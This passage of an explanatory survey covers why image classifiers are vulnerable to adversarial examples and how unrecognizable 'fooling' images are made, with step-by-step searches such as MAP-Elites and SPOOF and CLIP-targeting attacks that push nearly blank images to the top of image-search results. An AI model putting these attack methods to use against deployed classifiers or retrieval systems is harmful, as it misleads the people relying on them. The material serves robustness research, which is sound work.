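This work explains why random tests miss nearby boundaries, but not why the boundaries are nearby. The centres of the two balls are only 0.1 apart, a tenth of the radius, so the classes are close together in one direction by assumption. A point that crosses the boundary may be a normal member of the other class, whereas an adversarial photograph still shows its original object.

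### Rare errors that are close to everything

Another geometric argument starts from the mistakes that even a very accurate classifier makes. Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) by training a network to classify points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above 1.15 would classify every point correctly. The trained network made no errors on millions of new random points, but a search restricted to the spheres found misclassified points close to typical ones.

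In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Errors that cover a fixed share of the sphere are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap with a tiny share of the surface extends most of the way to the equator. If errors cover one ten-millionth of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.23, while two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. Gilmer and colleagues found that the errors of several kinds of trained network were nearly as far away as possible for their error rates. Such a network could become much more robust only if its errors on random points became extremely rare.

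It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs, which don't cover a sphere evenly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes a more general theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues. It covers images with values between 0 and 1 and a class whose decision region fills at most half of the space. An image drawn at random from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

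1 − *U* · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here *U* is the class's highest density, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole space have density 1. At ε = 1.74, the L2 length of a full 8/255 change on CIFAR-10, the subtracted term is about *U* times 0.000007. With *U* = 1, a change of label within that distance is almost certain. Once *U* exceeds about 150,000, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. In 3,072 dimensions, images would reach that density if they avoided just 0.4 percent of each value's range, and real photographs are far more concentrated than that.

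In 2019, Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated how strongly this geometry constrains the usual image datasets and found that it explains only part of the vulnerability of even the best-defended networks.

### The angle and shape of the boundary

Ordinary photographs fill only a thin part of image space, and researchers often picture that part as a curved sheet, or manifold. Training images constrain the decision boundary on this sheet but do little to constrain it elsewhere.

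Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary crosses the sheet at a shallow angle while still separating the classes on it. Suppose an image has two values. The first is near +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while the second stays within 0.01 of zero. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first value, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from a cat at (1, 0). A classifier with weights (1, 10) also labels every image correctly, because the second value can change the score by at most 0.1. But its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the same cat. The shortest path to that boundary changes the first value by only about 0.01 and the second by about 0.099, roughly ten times the furthest it gets from zero in real images.

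The two classifiers are about equally accurate on ordinary images. Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting, in which the classifier learns chance patterns in directions where images hardly vary. If so, stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, should move the boundary away from the images.

Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed the related "dimpled manifold" model in 2021. In their account, training first brings the boundary close to the whole sheet of images, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that leave each training image on the correct side. Two classes can be far apart along the sheet while the boundary lies just off it, so the shortest adversarial perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the sheet. To test this, they trained a separate network to approximate the sheet. Adversarial perturbations that stayed on the sheet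 had to be several times larger than those that left it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that tilting can't be the whole explanation, and instead emphasizes how many dimensions a network's class regions have. David Stutz and colleagues had found adversarial examples on the sheet as well. Those examples do not contradict the narrower claim that the *shortest* route to the boundary usually leaves the sheet. Experiments on what the perturbations contain give evidence against the separate claim that the tilt comes from overfitting.

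### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary images contain faint patterns that really do predict the class. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict labels, whether or not people can see it. An attack then only has to replace one class's faint pattern with another's.

They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if its value times the label is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image within the budget. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. In the line images, total brightness is non-robust at budgets where orientation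 is still robust. (Invariance errors come from the opposite problem, in which a network ignores a feature that people use.)

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the features in its last hidden layer for each training image. Starting from an unrelated training image, they then adjusted the pixels until the network produced nearly the same features. The new image received the label of the image whose features it matched. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets without any adversarial training and tested them on the original test images:

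| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images made with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

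Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the images were changed, so the data contribute to the vulnerability. The network was still much less robust than one produced by adversarial training.

The other experiment did the reverse, leaving only non-robust features to predict the correct class. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. To a person, every training image looked mislabelled. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network still labelled 63.3 percent of the unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

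With random labels, the perturbations might still have included some robust features. A stricter version of the experiment therefore moved every label to the next class on the list, so that all dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call dogs frogs and get every test image wrong. The trained network labelled 43.7 percent of test images correctly and gave only 16.2 percent the shifted label. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8 percent correct and 65.5 percent shifted.

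These results are hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial perturbations reflect only overfitting or random quirks, because a chance quirk of one network would not help another network learn to recognize dogs. The results also suggest that perturbations transfer because different networks can learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and cited adversarial perturbations from Preetum Nakkiran that neither transfer nor help train a good classifier.

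### Perturbations that use a network's own quirks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often attacks use predictive patterns and how often they use quirks of a single network, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs". For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. A perturbation that replaces a pattern that predicts the class should also affect the other four networks, while one that uses a quirk of the attacked network should hardly change their outputs.

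Their measure is the change in the four networks' average output, divided by the typical difference between two clean images of the old and new classes. A value of 1 means that the perturbation affects the other networks as much as a real change of class would. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.05:

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
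|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | 2.3% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on an ordinary network also affected the other networks, but at 1/255, about half affected only the network attacked. The boundary closest to an image may therefore be specific to one training run, with a boundary shared by other networks lying somewhat farther away. Altering the predictive patterns enough to fool the ordinary network took an average L-infinity change of 0.013, or about 3.3/255.

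Quirks make up only a small share at 8/255, but they are still there, since any perturbation available at 1/255 is also available at 8/255. The attack is optimized for high confidence in the target class rather than for the smallest perturbation, and with a larger budget it usually reaches that confidence by changing shared patterns.

Crawford and colleagues made a set of ordinary adversarial images and a second set designed not to transfer, then applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to both. The ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, while 85.7 percent of the non-transferring ones returned to their original label.

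Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, mainly removed the quirks. Their share at 1/255 fell from 51.4 to 9.2 percent. The method did not make the predictive patterns harder to change, which still took an average perturbation of 0.013. Adversarial training did make them harder to change, with an average of 0.051.

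### More features than dimensions

The way a network represents features internally could also make it vulnerable. Many researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlaps cause little interference when only a few features are active at a time.

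Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the reading for "dog", but activating all of them by that amount adds 0.5. An attacker can choose such a combination even if no natural image contains it. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

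Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using a small network that had to compress 100 features into 20 activations and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features were active, because the network stores more features in overlapping directions when each is active less often. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and it halved the average overlap in the pair of networks they examined closely.

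They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so they varied the strength of adversarial training in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, and used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. The more robust networks had lower errors. This fits both their account and that of Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that has learned to ignore non-robust features may have fewer features to reconstruct.

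Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the direction of the best perturbation more exactly. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so the true class is known after any perturbation. The network passes the evidence through a layer with fewer activations than there are classes, which makes the directions representing the classes overlap. The researchers calculated the best perturbation from these overlaps and compared it with the one an attack found. The cosine of the angle between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many activations as classes, the class directions did not overlap, and 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size found no adversarial examples,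 because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class.

They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each attack, they compared the change in the logits of uninvolved classes with the change predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two activations in the narrow layer, but this network classified only 58.7 percent of clean images correctly. With ten activations, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and the correlation fell to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 activations to 0.34 with 100.

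Overlap between class directions thus explains little about attacks on the more normal CIFAR-10 network, though overlap in earlier layers might still matter. Even without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a common form of regularization) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

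### Where the explanations conflict

The idea that many small changes add up is compatible with all the other explanations. It explains why chosen perturbations have a much larger effect than random ones of the same size, whether the sensitive direction comes from a tilted boundary, a predictive pattern or overlapping features. None of the other explanations requires the network to be linear all the way to the boundary.

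The strongest geometric claim, that the distribution of images makes nearby boundaries unavoidable, conflicts with the experimental results. With an L2 budget of 0.25, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 4.49 to 82.48 percent without changing the test images, so most images do not need to have a boundary within that distance. Geometry may still set a limit at larger distances.

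The boundary-tilting and predictive-pattern explanations can both apply to the same network. A boundary may tilt towards a direction in which images vary little because that small variation helps to predict the class. The disagreement is about whether such directions contain real information or chance patterns. The training experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that some contain real information, while the results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that the smallest perturbations often don't.

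Superposition and non-robust features are partly competing explanations for fragility. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it. The brightness classifier for line images is fragile without superposition, because it uses a single feature that overlaps with no others.

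In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, however, learning the same predictive inputs was not enough for attacks to transfer between small networks. When the input values were independent, separately trained networks learned the task with over 95 percent accuracy but arranged their class directions differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98 percent transferred. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a full-sized image classifier, which would require changing how its features overlap while keeping the data the same.

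## How unrecognizable images that get confident labels are made

The attacks described so far start from a photograph and try to stay close to it. Without that restriction, a search can start from static or a blank canvas and look for the image *x* that

maximizes the softmax value of a chosen class *t*, with every value of *x* between 0 and 1.

An image doesn't have to look like an object for a search to find that a network labels it confidently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images in several ways. They had hoped to produce recognizable pictures, but most of the results were television-like static or abstract patterns that the networks labelled with near certainty.

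### Breeding images

Nguyen and colleagues attacked two networks. LeNet, which classifies MNIST digits, had an error rate of 0.94 percent. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, mislabeled 42.6 percent of test photographs. Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. It doesn't need the network's gradients.

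The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one slot per class. Each slot holds the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that class. The search repeats three steps:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random and make a copy with random changes.
2. Run the copy through the network to get its confidence for every class.
3. Wherever the copy beats the stored image, put the copy in that class's slot.

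An image can therefore spread from one class to another. If a changed copy of the best "strawberry" image scores 0.3 for "bagel", and the best "bagel" image so far scores 0.2, the copy replaces it. Related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often ended up with similar images in the same run.

The results depended heavily on how the search represented an image. The *direct encoding* is the list of pixel values, which start as random noise. Each value initially has a 10 percent chance of changing in each copy, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because the values change independently, the images look like television static.

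The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network, separate from the classifier, that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The search changes the CPPN's units and connections instead of the pixels, so one change can affect the whole picture. The units apply functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which create regular patterns. A sine wave produces repeating stripes. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position *x*, measured from the centre, gives the same value at −*x* and *x*, so the left and right halves mirror each other. Visitors to PicBreeder, a website where people choose which images become the parents of the next generation, had already bred recognizable objects with CPPNs, so the encoding can represent them.

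### Static for digits, patterns for photographs

With the direct encoding, every run reached at least 99.99 percent confidence on LeNet for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations. The images still looked like static. CPPN images reached the same confidence after a few generations and had more structure. Those labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

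AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations with the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59 percent, although images for 45 classes reached 99 percent. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7 percent on real photographs that it labelled correctly. Its median on all test photographs was 60.3 percent.

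Many CPPN images contained a few features of their class. The "starfish" image had orange on blue, the "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. The search only has to find features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and it can leave out the rest of the object. Many images also repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had raised it. They concluded that the network relied more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure, since a real remote control has a limited number of buttons.

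Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, which have many classes in ImageNet. The network had seen more pictures of these animals, which may have made it harder to fool. Another possible explanation is that an image with general dog features raises the logits of many breeds at once, so softmax divides the confidence among them.

Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which needs access to the network's internals. They started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise and repeatedly followed the gradient of the network's confidence in a class until that confidence reached 99.99 percent. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Moving the pixel values slightly towards the average after each step made the images more recognizable but lowered the mean confidence to 98.6 percent. Maximizing confidence alone therefore does little to make an image recognizable.

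### Other networks and retrained networks

To test whether fooling images work on more than one network, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images on one and tested them on the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same label to 64.4 percent of the images, but both assigned at least 99 percent confidence to that label for only 6.1 percent. For the MNIST networks, the figures were 46.0 and 27.3 percent.

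Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 percent of images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3 percent of images evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The search still found images that got high confidence when it used the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2 percent, and images for 231 classes had reached 90 percent.

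Giving the network an extra class for fooling images did not protect it on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 CPPN images to the training set under an eleventh label, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. They then added 1,000 of the new images to the training set and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. The median confidence for the evolved images fell to 72.5 percent with the fourth network and 76.1 percent with the seventh, but rose again after each drop. It was 99.15 percent with the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training set.

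The defence worked much better on ImageNet. After the researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, the median confidence of new CPPN images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall. The added class needed about seven times as many images as a normal class, and the defence did not prevent fooling when the classes were the same size.

The retrained network had largely learned to detect the style of CPPN images. It assigned 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures to the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why the same defence failed on MNIST. The drop to 11.7 percent is good evidence that the network resists images from one generator, but not that it resists unrecognizable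 images in general.

### Changing one pixel value at a time

The CPPN images often contain features of their class, so a network might be responding to real evidence. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) raised this objection in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* and looked for images without such features, using single-colour images with a few altered pixels. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) report in *SPOOF* that this method worked on smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet, where they found a simpler search that succeeds.

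SPOOF starts from a black image and works on one target class at a time:

1. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour values.
2. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises, and undo it otherwise.

The search stops after 50,000 tries. It keeps no population of images, uses no gradients, and does not limit how many pixels can change. The images stay mostly black because few random changes raise the confidence.

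Gupta and colleagues tested SPOOF on AlexNet, on ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network of the same general type, and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also reran both evolutionary methods from 2014, first with the original number of tries per class and then with 50,000. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Search and tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
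|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The reruns show that AlexNet's low confidence in directly encoded images in the 2014 results came mostly from a short search. With about six times as many tries, static did slightly better than CPPN patterns. A failed search for fooling images is therefore weak evidence that a network resists them, just as a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust to small changes to a photograph.

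SPOOF changed only 2.35 percent of the pixels on AlexNet, 1.25 percent on ResNet-50 and 3.62 percent on ViT-B/16. It took between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours to cover all classes on each network, while the long CPPN runs took more than 70 hours. Mean confidence was lower than the median on AlexNet, at 75.42 percent, and on ResNet-50, at 79.53 percent, so a minority of classes stayed well below the rest. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41 percent, and the median passed 95 percent after 13,700 tries.

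ViT-B/16, the only transformer among the three networks, was the easiest to fool with static or sparse pixels, though not with CPPN patterns. Because only one transformer was tested, the cause could be its design, its training or something else. Starting from a white canvas slowed SPOOF a little, and starting from random noise slowed it the most. ResNet-50 was the most resistant when the search started from noise, while ViT-B/16 remained easy to fool.

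Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining defence, using 10,000 fooling images as an extra class. Median confidence before and after was:

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2,000 tries | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, 50,000 tries | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 tries before and 150,000 after | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

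The SPOOF paper concluded that retraining offers little protection, but it tested a weak version of the defence, in which only the last layer was retrained. AlexNet's median confidence for CPPN images fell only to 83.97 percent, whereas it fell to 11.7 percent in 2014, when Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network on a similar number of CPPN images. SPOOF also had three times as many tries against the retrained networks as against the originals, so its results before and after retraining are not directly comparable. ResNet-50 did become much harder to fool with directly encoded static, although the search still succeeded for 35.4 percent of the classes, down from 96.4 percent. The results show that retraining the last layer is usually not enough, but they don't show how well SPOOF would work against a network trained with such images from the start.

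### One image for many captions

CLIP, which compares the vector of an image with the vectors of phrases, makes a different kind of fooling image possible. An image can't have high softmax confidence for two classes at once, but it can have a high cosine with many phrases. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for images that beat real photographs on a whole list of captions. For captions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, they maximized

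the smallest of cos(*x*, *c*₁), …, cos(*x*, *c*ₙ).

Each step therefore improves the image's fit to the caption it matches worst. If the search maximized the average fit instead, it could produce an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly.

They compared three searches. The first starts from a random image and follows the gradient, producing an unrecognizable picture. The second needs only CLIP's scores and evolves the short code that the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns into a picture. The third starts from an ordinary picture and changes each pixel value by at most 15 of the 255 steps, so people can still recognize the original subject. Its result is therefore not strictly a fooling image, but what it shows is unrelated to the captions.

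The first test used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. A single image from the first search scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, one from the third scored at least 0.45, and the evolved image scored 0.32 to 0.38. Another test used captions for 25 random ImageNet classes and measured the share of real photographs of those classes that scored lower than the fooling image. That share was 99.92 percent for the first search, 97.92 percent for the evolved image and 99.76 percent for the third search. On average, the same images also scored higher than 74 to 89 percent of photographs in the 975 untargeted classes, probably because many of those classes are related to the targeted ones.

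Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the *modality gap*. CLIP places images and texts in separate parts of its shared space, so even a well-matched photograph and caption have a cosine of only about 0.3. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors of all captions have a cosine of 0.8 with their average direction. An image whose vector points in that direction would score 0.8 with every caption, while no photograph scores much above 0.3 with its own. Ordinary photographs do not produce such vectors, but a search over all possible pixel values might find an image that does.

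To test the explanation, they halved the distance between the average image and text vectors by shifting the two sets towards each other, while trying to keep CLIP's accuracy as high as possible. The existing fooling images then outscored only 1 to 3 percent of photographs in the targeted classes. New images made against the shifted model outscored 39 to 63 percent, compared with 98 percent or more before the shift. The gap therefore accounts for much of the effect in CLIP, but an attacker who knows about the shift can still make an image that outscores many photographs.

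### Nearly blank images

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, applied the SPOOF idea to image encoders. Their method, SPOOK, changes one colour value at a time on a white canvas and keeps the change if the image's vector moves closer to a target vector. Once a change is kept, that value stays fixed. Each target gets 50,000 tries.

For CLIP, the target was either the vector of "a photo of a {class}" or the average vector of five captions for one photograph in the Flickr30k collection. They also tested DINOv3, an image encoder that learned without any text. Its target for each class was the average vector of 50 ImageNet photographs. The table gives average cosines with the target, the share of colour values that SPOOK changed, and how often the finished image matched its own target better than the 999 others:

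| Encoder and targets | Blank canvas | Real photographs | SPOOK image | Values changed | Own target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet phrases | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.29% | 94.1% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28% | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet averages | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61% | 85.8% |

On CLIP with ImageNet phrases, SPOOK changed about 440 of the 150,528 values. Random changes to the same number of values put the right target first 0.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing. On DINOv3, SPOOK images had a higher median cosine than photographs, 0.64 compared with 0.61, but a lower average, because the search did very well on most classes and badly on some.

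The DINOv3 result shows that a gap between images and text can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 has no text vectors. There is a similar gap, though, because few photographs lie close to the average of 50 used as the target. When Gupta and colleagues instead gave CLIP the vector of a single Flickr30k photograph as the target, SPOOK images reached an average cosine of only 0.53, compared with 1 for the photograph itself, and their own target ranked first 41.2 percent of the time. So SPOOK images outscore real ones when the target is a phrase or an average that real images match imperfectly.

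BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images and text, had the same weakness. The researchers took 500 chest X-rays with their radiology reports and made a nearly black image for each report. These images had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with the reports, compared with 0.41 for the real X-rays, and 91.2 percent of them scored higher than the report's actual X-ray. With 500 X-rays and captions from published articles, both averages were about 0.45, and the nearly black images scored higher 55.2 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen the model and starting canvas after comparing several options, so a typical attempt might do somewhat worse.

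An image search system that ranks pictures by cosine similarity can therefore return a nearly blank canvas ahead of every real picture. Gupta and colleagues added 1,000 SPOOK images, one per class, to the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and searched the collection with the 1,000 class phrases. The SPOOK image for the class came first in 32.1 percent of searches, and in 54.8 percent when the collection had 50,000 photographs.

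### Blending a nearly blank image with a real one

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a SPOOK image is a faint version of a real photograph, with a few pixels that hint at the object. If it is, mixing in the photograph should strengthen the match. They blended images pixel by pixel, first from the blank canvas to the SPOOK image in 100 evenly spaced mixtures, then from the SPOOK image to a real photograph of the target in the same way. They did this for 1,000 targets in each of the three settings and measured the cosine with the target at every mixture.

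The cosine rose from the blank canvas to the SPOOK image. It often dropped sharply as the real photograph was mixed in, and some mixtures scored lower than both the SPOOK image and the photograph. The cosine recovered only when the photograph dominated the mixture. Adding a real photograph of an Irish water spaniel to a nearly white image could therefore make it match the label "Irish water spaniel" less well.

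This is good evidence against the faint-photograph explanation. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that SPOOK images lie in isolated pockets, away from real images, but the experiment does not establish that because it followed only the straight line between two images. A curved path might still connect them, just as a curve connects the two solutions in the parabola example.

SPOOK images also stop matching their intended phrases after many other changes. In a test with 64 ImageNet phrases, CLIP initially ranked the intended phrase first for 93.8 percent of the images. That fell to 14.1 percent after ordinary JPEG compression and to 4.7 percent after a crop that kept the central 90 percent. The dip in the blending experiment may partly reflect this fragility. In the 2014 ImageNet experiments, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence over ten crops and mirror images, so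 the search favoured images that kept high confidence when cropped.

SPOOK images rarely transfer to networks other than the one they were made for. When images made for one version of CLIP were tested on another version that divides pictures into larger patches, it ranked the target first only 1.1 percent of the time. DINOv3 did so 0.6 percent of the time. CPPN images transferred far more often, even between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Crawford and colleagues found a similar contrast near ordinary photographs, where some attacks change patterns that many networks share and others exploit the quirks of one network. CPPN images often contain visible features of a class, which other networks can also use, while the few hundred isolated pixels in a SPOOK image seem to work mainly through the details of a single encoder.

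### Whether the images really are unrecognizable

A fooling image, as defined here, is one that people assign to no class. Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but reported no experiment with people. They also noted that some of the CPPN images do resemble their class, including a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard and a strawberry. If people would also call a picture a chain-link fence, the network's label is not an error. The median of 88.11 percent was therefore calculated partly from images that are not fooling images.

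Psychologists later showed the 2014 images to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people preferred the network's label to a random one 74 percent of the time. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that when people had 48 labels to choose from, they agreed with the network's label only about 10 percent of the time. A few images that plainly show their class accounted for much of that agreement. Picking the best label from a list is also easier than recognizing an object without help.

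Later work still makes this assumption. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) makes this criticism of research on a related type of image, a photograph altered so heavily that people should no longer recognize it, although the network still gives it the original label. In a pilot study with five people, recognition of the most heavily altered images fell to about 8 percent, while the network labelled all of them correctly.

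Neither the SPOOF study nor the nearly-blank-image study tested whether people could recognize the images. Assuming they could not is safer here than for CPPN patterns, because a white canvas with 0.3 percent of its values changed leaves very little to recognize.

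## Why confidence stays high far from the training images

If a network divided its confidence evenly among the classes for images that people can't identify, a program could reject fooling images by setting a threshold for the highest confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) tried such thresholds on AlexNet and found that they helped only a little, because few images from unknown classes get low confidence for every known class.

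### Confidence only compares the listed classes

Softmax divides all the confidence among the listed classes, so a high value means that one class fits better than the others, not that it fits well. With two classes, the quantity that confidence is supposed to estimate is

p(cat | *x*) = p(*x* | cat) p(cat) / [p(*x* | cat) p(cat) + p(*x* | dog) p(dog)].

Suppose cat and dog pictures are equally common, and a certain pattern of static has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ among cat pictures and 10⁻⁵⁰⁰³ among dog pictures. The pattern will never appear in either group, but it is 1,000 times as likely among cat pictures, so the correct confidence in "cat" is 0.999.

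An ordinary classifier is a *discriminative* model, which estimates p(class | image) directly. A *generative* model also estimates p(image), the probability of the image itself. The usual training loss depends only on the confidence in the true class of each training image, so it does not reward a network for recognizing that an image is unlike the training images.

A discriminative model only has to separate the classes, so the decision region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that contains starfish photographs. A search can move deep into the region, away from both the boundary and the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues gave this as their leading explanation for fooling images.

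A search can also raise confidence by lowering the other classes' scores, without finding much evidence for the target class. If the target's logit is only 2 but the other 999 logits are all −10, the confidence is 99.4 percent. Bendale and Boult found that AlexNet gave many other classes very low scores on fooling images, and suggested this as the likely reason for its high confidence.

### Scores that grow with distance

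This explains why high confidence is possible far from the training images, but not why it is common there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks it is almost unavoidable at great enough distances. The family covers networks built from standard layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces and is exactly linear on each. The proof follows a ray from the all-zero image through some input *x*, that is, the points α*x* as α grows:

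1. Each piece is convex, so a ray that has left a piece can't enter it again. Because the number of pieces is finite, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. On that last piece, every logit is a straight-line function of α.
3. The logit with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, so the confidence in its class tends to one.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the steepest slope. That happens only in exceptional directions, provided no two classes have identical weights on the same piece.

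If two classes have equal logits at the start of the last piece, and the logits separate by 0.5 per unit of distance from there, the confidence at distance *d* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5*d*)). This gives 62 percent at distance 1, 92 percent at distance 5, 99.3 percent at distance 10 and 99.995 percent at distance 20.

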